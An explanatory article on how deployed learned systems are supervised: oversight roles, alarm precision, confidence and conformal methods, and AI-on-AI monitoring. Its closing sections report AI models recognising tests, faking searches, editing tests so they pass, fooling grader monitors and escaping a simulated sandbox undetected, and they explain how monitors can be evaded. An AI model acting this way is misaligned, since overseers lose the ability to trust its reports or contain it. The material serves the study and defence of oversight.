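# Deep-learning systems deployed under human supervision: how monitors work, how reliable they are and how supervision is audited

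## What does it mean to deploy a learned system under supervision?

Engineers build a deep-learning system by training a neural network rather than writing the program's rules themselves. The network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, and training changes those values until the network's outputs fit a large body of examples. Hospitals use such systems to pick out suspicious areas in scans, and carmakers use them to steer and brake. Software companies use them as coding agents, which are language models that write programs, run commands and edit files on a user's behalf. Nobody can yet guarantee how such a system will behave in every case. Organisations deploy many of them anyway, on the condition that people or other software watch what they do and can step in.

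The *supervised system* is the learned model being watched. A *monitor* is software, often a learned model itself, that examines the supervised system's inputs, outputs, actions or reasoning and flags or blocks some of them. A *human supervisor* is a person assigned to notice the system's errors and to correct or stop it, with the authority to do so.

Human supervision of a deployed system is largely unrelated to *supervised learning*, which is a way of training. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, describes supervised learning as learning from labelled data, in which each input comes with its correct output, as when a model learns to predict house prices from past sales. The labels provide the supervision, and they are used only in training. Human supervision begins once the system is in use, when the correct answers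 are often missing. A model trained by any method can be used under human supervision, though many models trained by supervised learning are used without it.

### Why testing is not enough

Engineers can check conventional software against a statement of what it must do, but a learned system usually has no such statement. For example, nobody has written down which patterns of pixels make a pedestrian. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) concludes that a learned model cannot reach the required level of safety alone, and proposes running it in parallel with a monitor. Developers cannot yet check a network by inspecting it directly either, so they have to try inputs and look at the outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes the inner workings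 of today's general-purpose models as poorly understood.

Test results hold for inputs like the ones tested, but the inputs in real use tend to change. Naveed and colleagues distinguish *data drift*, in which the inputs shift away from the training data, from *concept drift*, in which the right answer for a given input changes. A hospital may cause data drift by buying a new scanner. A crash in house prices causes concept drift for a model that predicts them, because the same house now sells for less.

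Language models can often recognise a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI model sorted transcripts into tests and real use. It classed at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test score will overstate how well it behaves in real use.

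Rarity is a separate problem, and it would remain even if test inputs matched real ones perfectly. Suppose a system fails on a fraction *p* of its inputs, each independently of the others. The chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a system fails on one in a million inputs, a test of 1,000 inputs has a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, while a million uses have a 63% chance of producing it at least once. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), typical test sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day.

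A model that makes no errors on a very large test may still fail many times in deployment. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) gives an upper bound of 5.3 failures per million for models that made no errors in an evaluation of one million cases. A service that handles a billion queries a day could fail 5,300 times daily without exceeding that bound.

Developers can learn more from their tests than this suggests. Jones and colleagues estimate how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour if asked repeatedly, then extrapolate from the highest of those probabilities. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an older model, had the unreleased model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour. Most of their predicted rates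 were within a factor of two to five of the rates after release.

One forecast was far too low. It concerned what the researchers call calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the actual figure was 35.2. They also point out that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. By the formula above, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%. Better forecasting is useful because it helps developers estimate roughly how much trouble to expect, but someone still has to catch failures when they happen.

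### Observe, judge, intervene, escalate, record

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide, intervene, and then monitor the result. It adds channels for passing problems to other parts of an organisation and a template for documenting the decisions. Together these make five steps, which apply to monitors as much as to people. One example from the paper is a hospital tool that searches head scans for bleeding and gives each scan a probability.

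The radiologist first has to observe the scan, the region the tool has highlighted and the probability. With a language model, the material to observe may include its *reasoning text*, the intermediate steps it writes before it answers or acts, which researchers also call its chain of thought. *Monitoring coverage* is the share of a system's activity that a monitor examines. *Monitorability* is how well one can judge the system's behaviour from what the monitor can see. Coverage can be high while monitorability is low. For example, a monitor might examine every command an agent runs and still be a poor guide if the harm lies inside files the monitor cannot access.

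The next step is judgement, which Gaube and colleagues treat as signal detection, where the supervisor gathers cues until there is enough evidence to act. People are prone to *automation bias* at this step, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it to be wrong. A radiologist who resists this bias and concludes that the tool has missed a bleed will intervene by overriding the finding and correcting the report. Software can also intervene through a *blocking check*, which an action must pass before it takes effect.

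*Escalation* means passing a case from an automated check to a stronger check or to a person when the first check is not enough. People also escalate problems to other people. In a hospital, a radiologist who keeps seeing a tool make the same error reports the pattern, and a governance committee may then restrict the tool to certain patients. In *deferral*, the supervised system itself hands a case to a person instead of answering it.

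Keeping a record is the least visible step, and the other steps depend on it. *After-the-fact review*, the examination of records once the actions are over, requires a log of what the system did and of what the supervisor decided and why. Records also let an organisation check its supervisors with *planted test cases*, which are known errors or harmful actions that it slips into the workload to see whether anyone catches them.

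Each step can fail even with a person assigned to it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a human supervisor is effective only with real power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. By that standard, an observer who cannot intervene is not an effective supervisor, and neither is someone whose stop button malfunctions. Self-control includes the ability to stay attentive. If watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, the job is at fault.

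### Approving, watching and reviewing

People in the field often use "human in the loop" for almost any kind of human supervision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises the action; and to machine learning, where the human's responses become training data. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) suggest replacing the metaphor with a causal test of what happens if the person does nothing.

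If the system stops and waits, the person is an approver. In the manual setting described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the coding agent Claude Code asks its user before it runs a command or changes a file. Several subscription plans now start in a more automatic mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Baum and Laux compare the approver to a gate. The weakness of gates is *approval fatigue*, the decline in scrutiny when a person has to approve many mostly harmless actions. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) says that approval given as a matter of routine is no oversight at all.

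If the system carries on by default, the person is a watcher who can step in, like a driver who watches the road while a driver-assistance system steers. A program that acts only when the user clicks "yes" needs approval, while one that acts unless the user clicks "no" within ten seconds is only being watched. The two may look nearly identical on a screen, but if the user steps away, only the second will act. A watcher also needs time to react. Baum and Laux give the example of automatic emergency braking, which is over too quickly for anyone to correct, so a person can influence it only by adjusting its sensitivity beforehand.

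A reviewer examines an action after it has taken effect. OpenAI, for example, runs a monitor that examines its internal coding agents' sessions after they end and sends suspicious ones to people, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). Someone who reads a flagged transcript can no longer prevent the action, but may be able to repair damage and can change the agent's future behaviour through its settings, permissions or training. Whether someone is a reviewer in this sense depends on whether the action has taken effect, not on how much time has passed. If a bank holds a day's automated decisions overnight and releases them only after a person has looked through them, Baum and Laux would not class that person as an after-the-fact reviewer.

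One person can hold several of these positions at once or move between them. For example, experienced users of Claude Code have moved from approving to watching. They approve fewer individual steps and interrupt more often, according to an Anthropic study summarised in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

### What an alarm is worth

Five quantities describe how well any supervisor, human or automated, does the job. *Recall* is the share of harmful or wrong cases that the supervisor catches, and the *miss rate* is the share that gets through, so the two add up to 100%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless or correct cases that the supervisor flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that really are harmful or wrong. The *base rate* is how common harmful or wrong cases are among all the cases examined. (Doctors say "sensitivity"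 for recall, and "specificity" for the share of harmless cases left alone.)

Recall means little without the false-alarm rate. A monitor that flags every input has perfect recall, and the system beneath it is perfectly safe and of no use to anybody. Precision, for its part, depends heavily on the base rate. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-alarm rate:

precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

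Suppose an agent performs 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous, and its monitor has 90% recall and a 0.5% false-alarm rate. In the second column below, dangerous actions are 100 times as common and the monitor is the same.

| | 100 dangerous actions | 10,000 dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions flagged | 90 | 9,000 |
| Dangerous actions missed | 10 | 1,000 |
| Harmless actions flagged | about 5,000 | 4,950 |
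| Precision | 1.8% | 64.5% |

In the first case, more than 98% of alarms are false. At five minutes an alarm, people would spend about 424 hours reading to find 90 dangerous actions. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could raise a false alarm on only about one in 11,000 harmless actions. The second case is much easier for the people reading alarms but much more dangerous, because the monitor misses 1,000 harmful actions instead of 10.

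The monitor is still useful as a first step in escalation despite its low precision, because it cuts a million actions down to 5,090 and keeps nine-tenths of the dangerous ones. If a second check with the same recall and false-alarm rate examined only the flagged actions, it would flag 81 dangerous actions and about 25 harmless ones, a precision of roughly 76%, but it would miss nine more dangerous actions. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic if both are similar models.

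In 2000, Stefan Axelsson argued that software for detecting network intrusions needs a very low false-alarm rate to be useful. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisits his warning and finds it still largely unheeded. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) repeats a standard example of the same problem from medicine. If 1% of screened women have breast cancer, and a mammogram has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, only about 7% of the women who test positive have the disease.

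Researchers have mostly tested monitors for AI agents on data in which attacks are common, which hides how many of a monitor's alerts would be false when attacks are rare. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors for misbehaving agents, including agents that an attacker has taken over by planting instructions in the material they read. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and no evaluation varied that share. The researchers then tested their own detectors with attacks at lower rates. One detector ranked attacked sessions above harmless ones about 88% of the time, a respectable score. But when 2% of sessions contained attacks, only 7.6% of its alerts were correct (its precision), or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. With the same recall and false-alarm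 rate, its precision would have been about 80% on an evenly split test set.

A detector's precision depends on the kind of harmless cases as well as their number. When Abbasi and colleagues changed only the proportion of harmless sessions that were hard to tell from attacks, the same detector's precision at the 2% rate ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%.

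## How can a monitor tell that a model's answer is unreliable?

Many monitors judge one prediction at a time. For example, when a classifier labels a photograph of a cell as normal or abnormal, the monitor either accepts the label or sends the photograph to a person. Nobody has worked out the right answer yet, so the monitor looks for signs that tend to accompany errors. Engineers have found such signs in the model's output, in the answers of other models, inside the network, and in conflicts between the answer and known facts about the world.

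### Confidence and calibration

The last layer of a classifier produces one number for each possible label, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits *z*₁, …, *z*ₖ into positive numbers that add up to one:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / (exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*ₖ)).

The classifier predicts the label with the highest value, and that value serves as the *confidence score*. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed using this score as a simple way to detect errors. It found that correct predictions tend to have higher scores than wrong ones, but warned that classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) compared the score with 18 other existing methods and found that it ranked errors better than all of them on ViT-B/16, a widely used image network.

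The softmax values are not guaranteed to be accurate, even though they look like probabilities. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that predictions made with a confidence of 0.9 are correct about 90% of the time. The expected calibration error measures how far a model is from this. To calculate it, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. A bin with an average confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 80% has a gap of 10 points.

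The usual fix for miscalibrated confidence is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number before the softmax. Engineers choose that number using labelled cases held out of training. For instance, if the logits for two labels are 4 and 0, the confidence is 98%, and dividing them by 2 lowers it to 88% without changing the predicted label. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, report that this step removed 85% to 95% of the calibration error in their earlier work on cervical cells.

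### Ensembles, internal features and constraints

An *ensemble* is a group of networks trained on the same task, often with the same data but different random starting values. Engineers average the networks' probabilities or measure how far they disagree. The networks tend to agree where the training data settle the answer, but may disagree elsewhere because each has generalized differently. If three networks give "abnormal" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, the average is 0.75, so the third network's output lowers the overall confidence. The method fails when all the networks have learned the same mistake, and it takes several times as much computation as running one network.

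Other monitors look inside a single network. Just before the final layer, a network represents each input as a long list of numbers, its *features*. ViT-B/16 uses 768 of them, and the confidence score compresses them all into one value. For any given image, Shin and Kim show, a small change in the features along 767 of 768 directions has almost no effect on the score. A distance monitor tries to use what the score discards:

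1. Engineers run the training images through the network and store their features.
2. The monitor computes the features of each new image in the same way.
3. It measures how far they lie from the nearest stored images, or from the centre of each class, allowing for how widely the class spreads (the Mahalanobis distance).
4. If the distance exceeds a threshold, it flags the image.

Monitors that measure how far an input is from the training data are often worse at catching errors than the model's confidence score. Shin and Kim compared them using AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random correct prediction above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. On altered and unusual images, confidence scored 0.85 for the network ViT-B/16, the distance to nearby training images 0.49 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.42. For a different network, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.81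 and confidence again scored 0.85.

Shin and Kim argue that these distances mostly repeat what the confidence score already reflects, which is how clearly an image belongs to one class. Their method removes the feature directions that carry this information, compares what remains with correctly classified training images of the predicted class, and combines the result with the confidence score. It matched or beat confidence alone in 382 of 385 comparisons, but the gains were small, from 0.8537 to 0.8545 on ViT-B/16 and from 0.8318 to 0.8406 on a network with weaker confidence scores. The method still misses images whose features are typical of the wrong class.

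Constraint checks test a model's output against rules about what is physically plausible, without using the network's internals. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that check the position and proportions of the box a detector draws around an object, or flag objects that vanish between video frames. Such rules can catch a pedestrian who appears to be ten metres tall or a lorry that turns into a bicycle. People can read and verify the rules, but someone who knows the application has to write them, and they miss the many wrong answers that are physically plausible.

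### Answering only when the score is high enough

In *selective prediction*, someone sets a threshold for the model's score. The model answers if its score reaches the threshold and otherwise abstains, usually by deferring to a person. The idea is older than deep learning. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) traces it to C. K. Chow, who derived the optimal trade-off between errors and abstentions for the idealised case where the relevant probabilities are known.

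Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 cell images and gets 100 wrong. It makes 6 errors on the 600 images where its confidence is at least 0.95, 24 on the 250 where its confidence is between 0.80 and 0.95, and 70 on the 150 where its confidence is below 0.80.

| Threshold | Images answered | Errors among them | Error rate | Images sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0 |
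| 0.80 | 850 | 30 | 3.5% | 150 |
| 0.95 | 600 | 6 | 1% | 400 |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 prevents 24 errors but sends people 250 more images, 226 of which the model had already classified correctly. (Papers on selective prediction use "coverage" for the share of inputs the model answers itself, which is different from monitoring coverage.) The better threshold depends on how serious the errors are and how valuable people's time is, so choosing it is a design decision. If a team has time to review only 150 images, the useful measure is the share of all errors that those images include, here 70%. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026) evaluates scores this way, on the grounds that a review team works to a single budget.

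A perfect score would rank every correct answer above every wrong one. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) use this ideal as a benchmark in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* If a model has overall accuracy *a* and answers a share *c* of cases, its best possible accuracy on those cases is 1 when *c* is at most *a*, and *a*/*c* when *c* is larger. The classifier above is 90% accurate, so with perfect ranking it could answer 900 images without an error. At the 0.80 threshold, it answers fewer than 900 and still gets 3.5% of them wrong.

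Rabanser and Papernot trace the shortfall to several causes. Some inputs are ambiguous even to the best possible model, the model may be too simple, the score may rank cases badly, there may be too little data to set the threshold accurately, and the inputs may have changed since training. Recalibration helps little with any of these because it rarely changes the ranking. With two labels, temperature scaling cannot change the ranking. For example, dividing the logits by 2 lowers a confidence of 0.95 to 0.81, but the same images stay above the threshold if it is adjusted in the same way.

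Albzour and Lam found that ranking can improve while calibration gets worse. They trained two small networks on 917 images of single cells from Pap smears, then compared the better network with the average of the two. Accuracy did not differ significantly. The better network could answer only its most confident 18.3% of cases before making an error, while the average could answer 72.8%. Yet the average was worse calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.034 against 0.025. When each answered every case, the average missed 14 abnormal cells and the better network missed 10. This may be because averaging reduces confidence in either network's mistakes but also reduces confidence that was justified.

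The 72.8% is less reliable than it looks because it depends on where the single most confident error falls, and the researchers could locate that error only because they had the answers. Also, about three-quarters of the cells were abnormal, whereas most slides in real screening are negative. There is stronger evidence that the average ranks errors better. The area under its curve of error rate against share answered was about half as large, and it was smaller in all five rounds of testing.

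The same rule applies to language models, given a suitable score. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) notes that performance then depends on how well the score ranks inputs by likely correctness. But a language model's raw probabilities apply to the next piece of text, so a true statement can score low because there are many ways to phrase it. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tests abstention on scientific questions and reports the error rate when the model answers 80% and 90% of them, which is easier to act on than one average over all thresholds.

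### What conformal prediction guarantees

A threshold that gave a 1% error rate last month is not guaranteed to do so next month. *Conformal prediction* replaces the single label with a set of labels and offers a limited guarantee of how often the set will contain the right one.

Suppose a hospital wants the set of labels to contain the right one at least 90% of the time. Its engineers take 99 calibration cases, which have known answers and were not used in training. For each case they compute a misfit score, such as one minus the probability the model assigned to the correct label. They sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the cut-off. For a new case, the set includes every label whose misfit score is no higher than the cut-off.

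The guarantee assumes that the new case is drawn in the same way as the calibration cases. The misfit score of its correct label is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls within the first 90 at least 90% of the time. In general, with *n* calibration cases and a permitted failure rate *α*, the cut-off is the score in place (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.

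This holds however poor the model is, because a poor model produces larger sets. A monitor can accept the answer if the set contains one label and defer if it contains several. KnowNo, a robot planner built on a language model, works roughly like this. If there are two bowls on the table and the instruction mentions only "the bowl", both remain in the set and the robot asks which one. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots run by general-purpose models, cites KnowNo as an example of asking for help only when the choice is ambiguous.

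The 90% is an average over all cases, so it can hide poor results for one group. If eight in nine patients have a common condition and their sets contain the right label 95% of the time, the sets for the remaining patients could contain it only 50% of the time and the overall figure would still be 90%. The guarantee also doesn't mean that 90% of single-label sets are right, although those are the answers a hospital would accept without review. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) addresses this by combining conformal prediction with selective classification, so that the guarantee covers the cases the model answers. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) points out that a limit on errors also needs a minimum share of cases answered, because a system could otherwise meet the limit by answering none.

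The most fragile part is the assumption that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Statisticians call this exchangeability, meaning that reordering the old and new cases would not change their joint probability. Data drift and concept drift both violate this assumption, and the guarantee then stops holding without any warning. Engineers can recalibrate on fresh cases, but they must first detect the change and obtain correct answers for those cases.

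### Taking the person's strengths into account

Selective prediction usually doesn't account for who receives the deferred cases. Albzour and Lam's classifier sends the images it is least confident about to a specialist, whether or not specialists read those images well. A blurred image, for example, may be hard for the specialist too.

*Learning to defer* trains the rule on cases for which both the model's answer and the person's are on record. If all errors cost the same and the person's time is free, the best rule is to defer an input *x* whenever

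P(person is right | *x*) > P(model is right | *x*).

If the model is right 70% of the time on a blurred image and the specialist 60%, the model should answer, but a confidence threshold of 0.80 would refer the image to the specialist. On a sharp image of a rare cell type, the model might be right 92% of the time and the specialist 99%. The threshold would let the model answer, although the specialist would make far fewer mistakes. To account for the specialist's time, engineers subtract a penalty from the specialist's accuracy before comparing it with the model's, so that small advantages no longer justify a referral.

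A deferral rule is hard to train because it needs many human answers, including answers to cases the model already handles well, and collecting them takes up the specialists' time that deferral is supposed to save. People also differ from one another, and the same person reads cases differently at the end of a long shift, so a rule trained on one specialist's answers may send the wrong cases to another.

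### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

Researchers call an input *out-of-distribution* if it comes from a different source than the training data. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that most work uses the term for new classes, such as a frog shown to a classifier that can only output "cat" or "dog". Some researchers also include familiar objects under new conditions, such as fog. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is attractive because it can be done without knowing the correct answers. Naveed and colleagues observe that operators use data drift as a stand-in for performance for the same reason.

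Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that an input's unfamiliarity is an unreliable sign that the model's answer is wrong. One of their networks classified 93.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly, so it was wrong on about one familiar image in sixteen. When they doubled the brightness, it was still right 80.4% of the time. A monitor that rejected all the brightened images as unfamiliar would have discarded about four correct answers for every wrong one.

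The researchers then simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images, one that never confused them with familiar ones. They tested it on familiar test images combined with 27 sets of unfamiliar ones. Even when the unfamiliar images showed new classes, on which the network is always wrong, the detector usually missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were altered or when someone had tampered with them to cause mistakes.

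In ordinary use, a detector of unfamiliar images could miss a far higher share of errors. If 100 of 10,000 images show new classes and a network is wrong on 5% of the familiar ones, it makes 495 errors on familiar images and 100 on new ones. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would then miss 83% of the errors.

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs make many mistakes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested 14 image networks with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, checks based on confidence and similar scores also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images. They attribute this to a network learning only what it needs to separate its own classes. They trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, so their features overlapped,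 and the Mahalanobis distance separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. Detectors also commonly reject familiar images. A familiar photograph containing several objects gets a low confidence score because more than one label fits.

Li and colleagues argue that the standard remedies do not solve this. With enough training data, the members of an ensemble converge on the same answers, so they disagree less even about an input, such as a dog, that fits none of the labels. Adding an "anything else" class works only if its training examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs the model later receives. Training a network to be uncertain about a collection of odd images improved detection on most tests, but it cut accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%. They suggest that for mild changes, such as noise or a different hospital's scanner, a model that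 stays accurate is often better than one that raises an alarm.

The same pattern appeared in text. BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, was 96.3% accurate on its own dataset. At the same kind of threshold, more than 92% of examples from each of two other datasets passed as familiar. One of those datasets uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model may have answered many of its passed examples correctly. A monitor meant to catch errors would be right to pass those examples.

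Test sets can also be misleading. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark whose "unfamiliar" images included a class from the training data. Correcting the flaw raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. Guérin and colleagues propose judging monitors by how well they detect the model's errors, which are easier to define than unfamiliar images. They ranked six monitors by how well they detected unfamiliar images and by how well they detected errors, and the two rankings differed. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) also judges monitors by the model's errors, while *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) scores the two abilities together.

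### Monitors for landing aircraft and for robots

Dario and colleagues tested three kinds of monitor on a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the range the system was designed for. The second compared each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges with those of the training images. The third checked whether the network's internal values fell inside boxes drawn around the values from its correct detections. The test used 2,212 synthetic images. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) is the source of the scoring method and calls the three columns safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost. All figures in the columns are shares of the full set of images.

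| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Unfamiliar images | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Model errors | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together, the three monitors rejected 48% of the wrong outputs (recall) but also 39% of the correct ones (the false-alarm rate). The monitor for unfamiliar images rejected 20% of the wrong outputs and 19% of the correct ones, hardly better than rejecting images at random. The check on operating conditions was only slightly better, rejecting 23% of the wrong outputs and 20% of the correct ones. The monitor for model errors rejected 20% of the wrong outputs but only 8% of the correct ones. Dario and colleagues conclude that these monitors make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

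The monitors ranked differently when the researchers damaged the images. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the monitor for unfamiliar images rejected every image. The monitor for model errors caught only about 6% of the mistakes, perhaps because the noise had distorted the internal values it uses. Rejecting everything is reasonable when a camera has failed. The unfamiliar-image monitor's rejections were less reasonable in light fog, where it caught 37% of the errors but also rejected 41% of the correct outputs.

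A robot's monitor also has to work quickly. In Code-as-Monitor, a system described by Dong and colleagues, a model turns a condition, such as an object staying in the gripper, into a short program. The program can halt the robot without calling the slow model again, but it misses failures that cause no visible movement. In AESOP, another system, a fast detector on the robot flags anomalies and a slower language model chooses a fallback. While the language model is choosing, the controller keeps the possible fallbacks feasible. The robot reached a safe region in every test scenario, far more often than with a planner that ignored the language model's delay.

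Dong and colleagues point out that a monitor may check the wrong condition, detect a violation too late, or detect it promptly but when no recovery is possible. A robot that is balancing or carrying a load can do harm by freezing, so stopping is not always a recovery. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) therefore recommends that engineers specify each monitor's signal and threshold, along with the required response, its deadline and who is responsible for resolving the problem. It also advises them to watch for gradual decline, such as a robot repeatedly revising its plan or losing grip strength, even if no single event counts as a failure.

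## How does one AI model monitor another?

People can use confidence scores and distance checks to judge whether a single prediction is right. A language model's work is harder to judge, because a chatbot's reply can be accurate and still help someone make a nerve agent, and a coding agent can take hundreds of steps that each look harmless. Developers therefore often use another model to monitor it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes using one frontier AI agent to monitor another as typical.

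### From instructions to a flag

METR, an organisation that tests AI models independently, built a simple monitor for experiments it published in January 2026. It gave a general-purpose language model an agent's assigned task, a transcript of what the agent did, and instructions to look for signs that the agent was also pursuing some other task. The instructions gave examples of behaviour to flag, such as writing a backdoor into code, and of behaviour to ignore, such as refusing to do the work. The monitor wrote a review that ended with an estimated probability that the agent had pursued another task.

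That probability has no effect until someone sets a threshold. METR ran agents on only their assigned tasks and chose the threshold at which the monitor flagged 5% of these innocent runs. For one pairing of monitor and agent, the threshold was 0.12, so a run that scored 0.03 passed even though the agent had been doing something else. The method needs a lot of innocent runs, because with 120 of them, only about six determine the threshold.

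Estimating the miss rate also requires known bad cases. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. When AISI built a monitor to detect models cheating in its tests, it revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tried it on cheating that people had found by hand. AISI still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. The cases people have found are probably easier to detect than the rest, so testing on them may underestimate the miss rate.

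A flag from the monitor can stop a reply halfway through, halt an agent, trigger a stronger monitor, alert a person or just add a line to a log.

Developers can train a monitor on labelled examples instead of writing instructions for it. A trained monitor can be much smaller and cheaper to run than one that follows instructions. But changing what it looks for takes new examples and more training, while anyone can rewrite instructions in an afternoon.

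### What the monitor has to go on

An agent's final message is poor evidence of what the agent did. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a program so that its tests pass, and the agent changes one of the tests instead. A monitor that receives only the final message sees "All tests now pass", which is true but doesn't mention the changed test. Final messages are short and quick to check, and they may be enough for monitoring a chatbot that can do harm only through what it writes.

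A monitor that sees the agent's actions may catch the edit to the test file. But the same edit would be correct if the test was faulty, and the actions don't show why the agent made it. Actions also reveal little about work the agent does without tools. METR's monitors struggled when an agent solved a secret extra problem entirely in its reasoning and then wrote only a few words in a notes file.

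Newer agents evade monitors of this kind more often. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5.2 tried to escape a weakly protected simulated sandbox while a monitor examined its actions but not its reasoning. It escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The version tested had its safeguards off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused.

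The agent's reasoning text might include a sentence such as "I can't get this to work, so I'll change the expected value," which reveals the motive, perhaps before the agent has changed the file. But including the reasoning can make a transcript too long for the monitor to read. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of METR's weakest monitors, could not fit 23% of the transcripts it had to review, mostly because of the reasoning they contained, and METR counted each of these as a score of zero. The full reasoning is also not always available. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, reports that outside users can see only a summary of the reasoning from several of Google's and Anthropic's models.

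A model's reasoning text can leave out things that shaped its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint statement by researchers from several organisations, called such text promising but possibly fragile evidence. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects it to become harder to use as models grow more intelligent.

A monitor can also receive the watched model's *activations*, the numbers its layers produce as it processes each piece of text. Activations exist whether or not the model writes down its reasoning, and obtaining them takes almost no extra computation because the model produces them anyway. People cannot read them directly, so a program has to learn from labelled examples which patterns accompany harm. Only someone with access to the model's internals can train or run this program, which rules out most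 customers of commercial models.

Giving a monitor more material to read usually helps, but not always. While monitoring models in training, Guan and colleagues found a few cases where text in an agent's final answer had fooled the monitor. The agent had probably learned to write such text to get higher scores from the model grading it.

### Classifiers that guard a chatbot

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers protect a chatbot against *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around its safeguards. The "constitution" is a set of written rules about which content is allowed. Anthropic uses it to generate artificial conversations and trains language models on them to tell harmful content from harmless. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the reply. It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations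 by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the chatbot.

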